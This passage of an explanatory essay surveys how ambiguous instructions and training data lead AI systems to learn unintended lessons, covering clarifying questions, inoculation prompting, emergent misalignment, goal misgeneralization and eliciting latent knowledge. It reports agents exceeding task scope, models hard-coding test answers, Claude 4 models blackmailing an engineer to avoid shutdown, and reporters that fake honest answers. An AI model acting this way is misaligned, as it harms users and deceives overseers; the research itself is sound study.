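| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The estimates are generous because they assume that each answer supplied everything missing from the task. Even with that assumption, answers would have helped most when the goal was missing and hardly at all when constraints were missing. An agent without a goal can't get far, so it has a reason to stop and ask, whereas one that doesn't know a data source is off limits can finish the job without noticing anything wrong.

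The zero in the last row looks worse for the agents than it is, since nobody can be expected to follow an unstated rule unless there is reason to suspect it. Some unstated rules are easy to suspect. For example, a careful employee who found a file of someone else's passwords would probably check before using it, even if no one had forbidden it.

In the third study, Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions. When they removed scope, technical terms and preferences together, the reports' scores against the original questions fell by 26% to 65%. One original question was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. When they removed only the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

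The researchers sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. On the questions with the most information removed, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the set of questions. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in at most 2%. In most sets, at least 70% of responses showed no sign that the agent had noticed the gap. DR Tulu's public version doesn't support a continuing conversation, so its users could have answered a question only by starting again.

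Stating an assumption didn't lead to better scores. In three of the four conditions, scores had dropped more for reports that stated an assumption than for those that showed no awareness of a problem. That may be because agents noticed only the worst gaps. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that readers can see straight away if a report isn't about their question.

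### When a question is worth asking

If these agents had asked about everything, they would have made fewer mistakes but would have been tiresome to use. A simple rule compares the cost of a question with the cost of guessing. Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is acceptable, and suppose the user's answer would settle the matter. Then:

```
ask if  (1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess  >  cost of asking
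```

If the probability p that its guess is right is 0.9, a model should ask when a mistake would do more than ten times as much harm as the interruption. A chatbot that puts a list in the wrong order can redo it in seconds, so it should usually guess. An agent about to delete a company's database should ask even if p is 0.999.

Expected information gain doesn't account for how much a wrong guess would matter. A question about file names and a question about which database to delete can both have an expected gain of one bit. Kobalczyk and colleagues include a cost of asking in their formula, but in their tests they give every question the same cost. They note that open questions take more effort to answer than yes-or-no ones.

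By this rule, agents should ask more often when a mistake would do more damage, even if the instruction is no vaguer, but the agents in UnderSpecBench hardly did. They exceeded the intended scope in 60% to 77% of runs on tasks involving shared systems, such as those that direct a website's traffic or monitor its servers, compared with 38% or fewer on tasks that changed a single file or other contained object. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved when agents work on shared systems.

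It's also hard to avoid needless questions when most requests are clear. Suppose one request in ten needs a question, and a model asks one for 60% of those requests and 20% of the others. Out of 100 requests, it will ask six useful questions and 18 needless ones. Users who get three needless questions for every useful one may stop reading them.

Something like this may already happen when agents ask for permission to take a particular action. Claude Code's users approve 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic figures that Ji and colleagues cite. At that rate, each answer would provide only 0.37 bits of information on average, even if users considered every prompt carefully. The few refusals may prevent serious mistakes, but a user who has just approved thirteen prompts in a row may not look closely at the next one.

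When the agent asks also matters. Asking a researcher for a date range before a long search takes a few seconds. If the agent doesn't ask, the researcher may have to read the whole report to discover the problem and then wait for a second search. But for users who haven't yet decided what they want, a rough draft may be more useful than a question, as long as the agent can easily undo the work.

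## When the training data themselves fit more than one lesson

A user who gets a wrong answer to an ambiguous prompt can reword the prompt. But fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model's weights, so a wrong lesson learned from ambiguous data carries over into every later conversation until someone notices and retrains the model. Although training sets are much larger than prompts, the extra examples help little if they all fit both the wrong lesson and the intended one.

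### Spanish in capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, built one of the simplest training sets with this problem. They rewrote every answer to a set of short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After being fine-tuned on this set, GPT-4.1 also answered ordinary chat requests in Spanish and in capitals.

Suppose the developer wanted only the capitals. Spanish and capitals always occur together in the training answers, like shape and colour in the red squares and blue circles, so more of these answers would not show which one was wanted. Answers in English capitals would, but somebody would have to write them. Tan and colleagues kept the answers unchanged and put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. After training, they removed it. The model then almost never used Spanish for chat requests and still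 often wrote in capitals, though less reliably than before. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

They call this inoculation prompting. It also works when the two traits occur in different examples. A model fine-tuned on a set of answers, half in Spanish and half in French, used Spanish for about 60% of its chat replies and French for about 40%. When only the Spanish examples included the instruction, the model reliably replied in French.

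A model learns less Spanish when its training prompts ask for Spanish. The table shows which rules fit the training answers in each case.

| Rule | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Always use Spanish | Fits | Fits |
| Use Spanish only when told to | Does not fit | Fits |
| Always use capitals | Fits | Fits |
| Use capitals only when told to | Does not fit | Does not fit |

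The instruction makes the training data more ambiguous about Spanish, because it allows a lesson that the answers alone had ruled out. It works because the model's prior favours that lesson. A chat model already tends to reply in the user's language unless told otherwise, and with the instruction it can keep doing so and still fit every example.

Tan and colleagues explain the effect through the training process: the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. In the usual training method, the loss on a word depends on the probability p that the model gave it, and so does the pressure to raise that word's score:

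```
loss = −log p
pressure = 1 − p
```

If a model would start its answer in Spanish 1% of the time, the training pressure towards Spanish is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 95%, the pressure falls to 0.05. The instruction doesn't change the probability of capital letters, so training still pushes the model towards them.

A two-stage experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to speak Spanish when its instructions were "You are Bob." In the second stage, "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as the plain instruction did. But a matching link between the name Alice and capitals had a weaker effect, and the researchers don't know why.

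### A user who is always right

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a second October 2025 paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on more practical problems. In one test, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The user was always right, and the model always praised the user and then worked through the calculation. These conversations fit both "agree with the user" and "check the answer, and agree if it is right". Examples in which the user was wrong would have distinguished the two rules.

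Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more likely to confirm wrong answers. Telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced this tendency with most wordings, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the sums. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

In another test, every training solution to a programming exercise was hard-coded to pass the one visible test. These data were more wrong than ambiguous, since a hard-coded answer doesn't solve the exercise. Inoculation still helped. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only the visible test, the model later wrote more correct programs than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. With two of the four instructions, it did better than before training, presumably because it had learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions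 from the bad solutions.

Wichers and colleagues also looked for a way to choose the instruction. The instructions that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the Qwen model hard-code its answers before training, but they still inoculated it. This does not fit easily with the explanation based on surprise. Perhaps the instructions raised the probability of hard-coding, but too little to show up in the samples.

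### What the instruction leaves behind

Inoculation requires the developer to know about the unwanted trait beforehand. A developer who never noticed that the users in the data were always right would not think to write an instruction about it. Wichers and colleagues also found early signs that inoculation's effect weakens with longer training.

A less obvious limit is that the model may learn to show the trait when the prompt contains something like the instruction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Their inoculating instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, these models almost never gave their name as Hitler, whereas models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. With the instruction restored,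 the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite.

The training data did not settle whether the trait should depend on the instruction's meaning, some of its words, or its general form, since every training example contained all three. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that bring back a suppressed behaviour tend to put the model in internal states close to those it was in during training. Similar wording was a poorer predictor. The result is a correlation, based on two behaviours in one family of models.

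Part of inoculation's success might then be an artefact. If any fixed instruction is present throughout training and absent from the test, whatever the model learned may fail to appear because the test looks different. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a finding by Riché and Warncke that fixed training prompts can make wanted traits depend on the prompt too. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding the language C#, worked much less well. *Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes pairing ordinary prompts with a small set of clean examples, which show only the wanted behaviour, and using the mixed examples for the rest of training. The clean examples disambiguate the task, so this method relies less on the model's prior.

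*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. The researchers train one adapter to produce only the unwanted trait and freeze it. With that adapter attached, they train a second one on the mixed data, then discard the first. Because the first adapter already supplies the trait, training puts little pressure on the second to learn it.

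Training with the adapters works even for traits that no instruction can produce. In one test, the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher that the model could not use on request. The developer wanted the model to learn French without the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed, but models trained with the adapters learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although they saw no unencoded French in training.

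Across nine tests, the simplest kind of adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. It left no surprising triggers in the three tests that included a check for them. The differences in average performance were uncertain, and variants that kept more of the wanted trait brought some of the triggers back.

Both papers from 2025 studied only fine-tuning on written answers. For reinforcement learning, Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and others from Anthropic's production training. When models learned to cheat on tests there, inoculation prompting reduced the resulting broad misbehaviour by 75% to 90%.

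### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known early example of this problem comes from reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and others, 2022) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple platform game in which reaching a coin earns a reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

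In training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned exactly the same rewards, however many levels the agent played. A level with the coin in the middle separates the two goals, as the blue square does in the earlier example. The agent still ran and jumped competently there, so the researchers described the problem as a misgeneralized goal rather than a lack of skill.

A second paper from 2022, by Shah and others, has the subtitle *Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals*. The specification here is the rule that gave out rewards, which was correct and would have rewarded the coin wherever it was. The case is still ambiguous because the agent never received that rule, only rewards on particular levels, and those rewards fit both tasks.

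The agent's behaviour in CoinRun does not show that it had learned a goal. An agent that had learned only to keep moving right and jump over obstacles would also run past the coin. That would make CoinRun much like the stars and moons example, where a network learned position instead of shape. The training levels were ambiguous either way, but predicting what the agent will do in a quite different game would require knowing whether it had learned a goal or only those movements.

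### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for coding help, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes the user had not asked for. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that a model trained on 6,000 examples gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Both figures come from the same experiment, so a misalignment rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add that rates also depend on which model judges the answers, and that two fine-tuned models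 with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

The training data fit at least two lessons. The narrow one is to put security holes in code and otherwise behave as before, while the broad one is to be an assistant that harms people, including by sabotaging their code. No example showed how to answer a question about history or medicine, so the data ruled out neither lesson. The model followed the broad lesson only some of the time, and still gave acceptable answers to most questions.

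Two control experiments by Betley and others fit this reading. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code alone wasn't the cause. Models also did not become misaligned when they were trained on the same insecure answers but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. A helpful assistant would have given the same answers to those requests, so the data were no longer evidence of a harmful one.

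If the problem is ambiguity, ordinary helpful conversations should help resolve it, since they contradict the lesson "harm people in general". Dubiński and colleagues mixed such conversations with the insecure code. They then asked the eight questions both unchanged and with an instruction to answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look like the training data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

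| Share of insecure code | Model | Questions as they stood | Answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

As disambiguating examples, the conversations ruled out misbehaving everywhere but left open misbehaving whenever the prompt looks like a coding task. On such prompts, the model still followed the broad lesson, since its harmful answers were about people and politics, not code.

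Another of their training sets consisted of recipes that contained poison if they used fish and were harmless otherwise. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the remark "I feel bored on a road trip" was changed to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Even though the training set included harmless recipes of the same form, the model extended the lesson from fish recipes to fishing.

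The control with the security class also produced more misalignment than it had seemed to. When Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the eight questions in text about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 models trained on that control set gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Tan and colleagues showed that a model can learn the narrow lesson alone, or nearly so. They put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and removed it after training. The models still wrote insecure code, but were misaligned much less often elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues later found that models inoculated this way misbehaved under some harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

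### Why a model might favour the broad lesson

It isn't obvious why a model should learn the broad lesson rather than the narrow one. GPT-4o had behaved well on nearly everything before this training, and learning the narrow lesson would have changed its behaviour much less. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as still contested, largely because each explanation rests on different data, models and training methods.

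Nadaf distinguishes two kinds of explanation. In the first, the model uses the training data as evidence about who wrote them. An author who secretly sabotages code probably means harm elsewhere too, and a model trained to predict human writing has had a lot of practice at inferring what sort of author wrote a text. This is close to Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning, except that the model infers a kind of author instead of a kind of document. In the second, the breadth is a by-product of training, because the changes that make insecure code more likely happen to affect other behaviour as well.

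To test these ideas, Nadaf looked for traces of a harmful character in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity followed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine. When Nadaf blocked that pattern throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to a model with no harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

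This is good evidence that the broad lesson uses something the model already had. It doesn't show that the model will learn the narrow lesson once the broad one is unavailable, because blocking the pattern also removed the bad advice that the training was meant to teach. One result also counts against the explanation based on the author's intentions. Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the version for a security class gave 4.5% to 8.0%. If that explanation were right, the security-class version should have produced fewer misaligned answers.

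Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed number of harmful examples over four subjects instead of one produced more broad misalignment. The ambiguity reading predicts this because each new subject rules out more of the narrow lessons. For example, the lesson "give bad medical advice" doesn't fit examples of bad financial advice.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents of pretraining text for passages that activated similar patterns behind the misbehaviour, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If characters who do one wicked thing in stories are usually wicked by nature, a model trained on those stories could acquire a prior in favour of the broad lesson. The search identified texts that activate the patterns, but did not establish that the patterns came from those texts.

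*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a different sort of explanation, argued by Soligo and others, in which general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment confined to one task. Learning to be harmful only in medicine may take more changes to the weights than learning to be harmful in general.

Li and colleagues doubt that these models acquire a general evil character. They measured how close each of 822 chat prompts was to the training data in the model's internal representation before any harmful training. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They appear to have calculated this correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which would make it look stronger than it is for single prompts. When they simply instructed a model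 to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

These results are compatible with the ambiguity reading if the training data fit more than two lessons. Many rules are broader than "only insecure code" but narrower than "harm in every conversation". One is "harm in conversations that resemble the training data", and Li and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues both found models behaving roughly this way.

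In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others behaved harmfully but still identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A model that had taken on a single consistent character would presumably not do this.

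### Economics answers with a slant

A model can learn a broad lesson from data that look innocuous, and the lesson need not be harmful. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. One version of the answers leaned right and the other left, but both were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. Each model then shifted in the direction of its training answers on subjects absent from the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment.

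The table shows the average shift on those other subjects, as scored by a language model. Positive numbers are shifts to the left.

| Training data | Number of questions | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.17 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.19 |
| Practical business advice, left-leaning | 62 | +0.13 |
| Practical business advice, right-leaning | 62 | −0.14 |
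| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.15 |

The last three sets resemble what a company might use. A company that wanted a model to answer staff questions about hiring would probably not think to test its answers about the environment.

The model trained on right-leaning economics produced extreme content in 28% of its answers to eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", while the original model produced none.

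This looks like the same ambiguity as with insecure code. The training answers fit both the task "take this line on economics" and the task "answer as someone who would take this line on economics". The left-leaning and right-leaning sets used the same questions but pushed the model in opposite directions, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the shift. The shift reached everyday subjects such as holiday plans and food, but answers to a set of control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

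A balanced set of economics answers also moved the model to the right politically, so some of the shift may come from the subject or the academic tone. The models trained on right-leaning answers also came to prefer turning right at a fork in the road and stirring clockwise. A conservative outlook doesn't imply either preference, which suggests that some of the effect is just association between words. In a smaller Gemma model, the shifts were only −0.04 and +0.09.

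Tone alone had a large effect in another of their experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on accurate answers about food safety, rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's resistance to users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Although the answers were accurate, they also fit the lesson "write like people who believe in cleansing diets".

Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with putting five of the training examples in a prompt. On new economics questions, the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, the shift was usually in the same direction but much smaller. They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies the shift, and suggest prompting as an easy way to preview it. The comparison isn't quite even, because the fine-tuned model was trained on 200 examples, four times each. Prompting can also miss effects of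 fine-tuning. For example, a prompt with examples of insecure code did not reproduce the broad misalignment that fine-tuning on them causes.

Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary helpful data partly helped. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed from the original model on all ten political subjects, while the right-leaning model still differed on only two. Ordinary helpful data may contain little about politics, in which case they would rule out few of the political lessons.

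### Sports teams

In a similar experiment, reported in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. Each training set had just under 100 examples, all answers to the question "What's your favorite sports team?" Terry predicted beforehand that if the models inferred what sort of person supports these teams, the southern one would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

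Fine-tuning changed both models' political answers considerably, and in similar ways. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage 9 out of 9, while both fine-tuned models sometimes rated theirs 1. Both also supported gun rights more than the original did. Neither moved clearly to the left or the right.

Terry suggests that the models may have learned simply to voice opinions. The original model usually denied having any, and every training example stated a preference. That would also be a broad lesson, but both training sets would have taught it. Alternatively, the training may just have made the models less coherent. The coastal model once explained its support for abortion with a remark about taco ingredients. When asked to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes replied "My response should have been a 9",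 and sometimes argued for marriage equality.

The experiment used one model, one set of training settings and nine questions, so a regional lesson might still appear under other conditions. The comparison with the coastal model is still useful, because without it the southern model's occasional opposition to gay marriage would have looked like the predicted conservative shift. The coastal model gave similar answers, so the region of the teams was probably not the cause.

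## Does ambiguity mean that models will not learn what their designers meant?

The models trained on insecure code or slanted economics answers learned more than their examples strictly showed. A general argument suggests that some unintended learning will happen however careful the designers are:

1. Every specification is finite.
2. Several tasks fit it that differ on cases that matter.
3. The learner's prior settles what the specification leaves open.
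4. In some of those cases, the prior differs from the designers' own assumptions.
5. So in some of them, the model will do something unintended.

This conclusion is limited to some cases, not most, and "something unintended" could mean anything from a missing visa reminder to an attempt at blackmail.

A specification can be finite without being ambiguous. "Output the sum of the two numbers" is seven words long and settles infinitely many cases for anyone who understands it. Goodman's riddle shows that some other rule will fit any finite set of examples, but a rule like "grue" matters only if a learner might adopt it. Whether several plausible tasks fit a specification but disagree on important cases is an empirical question. There are probably few such tasks when the intended task is adding numbers, and a great many when it is being a good assistant.

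The claim about the prior is close to a logical truth, because if two tasks fit the specification equally well, something else has to decide between them. "Prior" then has to cover everything else that affects the result, including the network's design, its pretraining and chance. Chance is included because image classifiers that differed only in their random seed behaved differently on pixelated pictures.

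Most of the disagreement is about whether the model's prior differs from the designers' assumptions, which is an empirical question. If it does, the conclusion follows, as long as the disputed cases come up in use and nobody corrects the model first.

### Do models already assume what their designers assume?

Optimists expect language models to fill the gaps in a specification much as its designers would, because the models learn from a vast amount of human writing and then from human feedback. This view is sometimes called "alignment by default".

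Even researchers who worry about the problem have found a version of this plausible. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered training a model to answer questions about events it has predicted. They thought the simplest way for the model to answer might be to put into words what it had already worked out. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are more confident. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they conclude from experiments with Anthropic's Claude models that "it is possible to do principled alignment training that generalizes" to situations unlike the training data.

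OpenAI researchers have reported similar results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* (2026), they trained a model with reinforcement learning that included a small share of conversations rewarding traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The health data fit both the narrow lesson "be honest about health" and a broader one, and the model seems to have learned something broader, a benign counterpart to emergent misalignment.

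These results show that a model's prior often helps its designers. But average agreement between a model and its designers is weak evidence of how the model will handle rare cases. Suppose a specification is ambiguous for 1% of requests, and a model interprets 99.9% of those as its designers would. In a billion requests, it will still do something unintended 10,000 times. That error rate is excellent if the mistakes only affect formatting, but not if some of them delete databases.

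Testing can't easily rule out rare disagreements between the model's reading of a task and its designers' reading. Designers would need thousands of randomly chosen cases to be fairly sure of catching a disagreement that arises once in a thousand, and the result would apply only to cases like the ones they tested. Running the model repeatedly on the same case doesn't help much, because every run may produce the same wrong reading.

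In Anthropic's fictional tests of "agentic misalignment", Claude works as an agent with access to a company's email and learns, for instance, that an engineer is about to shut it down. Claude 4 models sometimes responded by blackmailing the engineer. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat with no examples of an agent using tools. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems in such stories do.

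Two results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is expected if the safety training had attached good behaviour to a particular character. Further training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The second result is weaker evidence about the original cause, because the stories may have taught good behaviour directly as well as changing what the model expected of AI characters.

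If the explanation is right, the optimistic view has a weakness. A model trained on human writing learns what people expect an AI to do, and in fiction that is often the opposite of what they want.

Designers may also want something that most people don't. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a deliberately extreme case, in which the designers prefer any poem that mentions the sun. Its method labels examples using only what a pretrained model already associates with the task description, which in this case was to judge which of two poems is better. The method did no better than guessing. The researchers' point is that no method could have done better without being told about the sun, because a model can't infer an unusual preference from assumptions that most people share.

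### Finding and labelling the disputed cases

Designers can look for cases on which the candidate tasks disagree and label them, rather than leave the choice of task to the model's prior. Researchers have used active learning to find such cases, including birds on the wrong backgrounds. With enough of these labels, the tasks that still fit might differ only on cases that nobody cares about.

Kutasov and colleagues tried this with agentic misalignment. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the tests, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant never took the unethical option. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

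Training on better responses to the same kind of scenario worked much better, but it didn't fix behaviour in all other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in a test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The labelled cases no longer distinguish a model that has learned the principle from one that has only learned to behave well in that type of scenario.

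So designers can reduce the number of disputed cases by labeling them, but they can label only the cases they have thought of. They also need to know the right label, and for some questions nobody knows it.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. One part, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a few would produce a good-looking video by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera.

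To predict that video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The designers therefore train another part, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Two reporters fit all the labels. The "direct translator" reports what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond, while the "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

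| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen in plain view | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, tampering too subtle for people to detect | No | Yes | No reliable label |

The last row is like the blue square in that it is the only one on which the candidates disagree. But people cannot label the subtle theft correctly, as they could the blue square, because it is by definition one they would miss.

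Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose the training set includes a subtle theft that someone has labelled "Yes". For a learner that expects 5% of labels to be wrong, that one label favours the human simulator by 19 to 1. Random errors tend to average out as labels accumulate, but mistakes of this kind all favour the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of getting better labels. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. An operator who exploits one of a hundred flaws in the camera's software knows about that flaw, even if an observer who checks three others misses it. These labels rule out a reporter that copies the observer, but not one that copies a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

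AI assistants could help people understand more and so label harder cases. But training a large network may take fewer resources than discovering the same thing through research that people can follow. The system might then use facts that are impractical to explain, and a reporter that copied the best-informed person would miss them. A third proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. But such a model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, in which case people couldn't use it to say where the diamond is.

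In the report, Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if it fails in even one conceivable case, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show that better labels don't guarantee an honest reporter, but they don't show that training will usually produce a human simulator. They chose this standard because methods that work on today's systems might fail suddenly on more capable ones. They expected significant progress by the end of 2022.

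Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into a theorem. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. With U as the intended goal, V as another goal and S as the set of training situations, the condition is:

```
for every s in S:   best policies for U in s  =  best policies for V in s
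```

Suppose the person or system that evaluates the answers makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce an agent that copies the evaluator instead of an honest agent. The result is stronger if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, because any agent that earns the most reward possible has to copy those mistakes.

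The theorem for a perfect evaluator assumes a training method that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, but real methods have priors that favor some of these agents over others. So the theorem proves that correct feedback isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't show whether a particular network would tend to learn honesty anyway. Designers therefore have a reason to look at the prior, or at something other than the model's answers.

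### Proposed answers

Five years after the report, nobody has a method that reliably produces the direct translator. The proposals differ mainly in what they use to distinguish the two reporters when both fit the labels.

Some proposals change the training score to favour honest reporters. A human simulator's answers depend only on what people can see, so one idea is to reward answers that are hard to predict or that respond to changes in the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which a dishonest reporter could use that internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers would vary as required without giving any information about the diamond.

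Others rely on the hope that a model has a simple internal representation of truth. "Easy-to-hard" methods train on easy questions with known answers and apply what the model learns to hard ones. Unsupervised methods use no labels and look for an internal pattern that behaves as truth should, for instance by taking opposite values for contradictory claims. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both kinds on data with another feature that the methods could pick up instead of truth.

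In one test, political statements were labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, which were unrelated, and the prompt specified which to judge. Most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about correctness. Similarly, with online comments, they picked up toxicity rather than other features. Combining the two approaches, or several predictors, helped only partly, and no technique did well reliably. This is the same feature bias as in earlier experiments, but in a more serious setting. The methods find whatever feature is most salient to the model, which often isn't truth. The model tested was a small Llama without human feedback training, and it answered without reasoning, so a current model might do better.

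A more recent approach translates a model's internal activity into text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies two networks attached to a Qwen model. One describes an internal state in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description. The researchers test whether the descriptions reveal things the model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

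The reward in this method depends on the reconstruction, so no human has to judge whether a description is true. This avoids the ambiguity in the diamond case but may introduce another, because a description could help the second network rebuild the state and still mislead a human reader.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then, once it is deployed, asking for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. If the model learns how judgments change as evaluators improve, it might extend the trend to answers that people can't check. But the training data would also fit the rule "answer as the best available evaluator would", which gives different answers only in cases where no available evaluator can tell the difference.

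### Knowing what was meant and doing it

The human simulator understands the question. Christiano and colleagues count a case against a training method only if the model understands the question and its calculations show that the answer is wrong. Improving the model's understanding of people wouldn't fix this, and might make its simulation of them more accurate.

Inferring what someone meant is different from being disposed to do it, and task ambiguity concerns inference. A learner that has seen only red squares and blue circles can't tell what to do with a blue square, even if it is determined to do what the labeller wanted. The labeller can remove the ambiguity by saying "sort by shape", but a learner could understand that instruction and still sort by colour.

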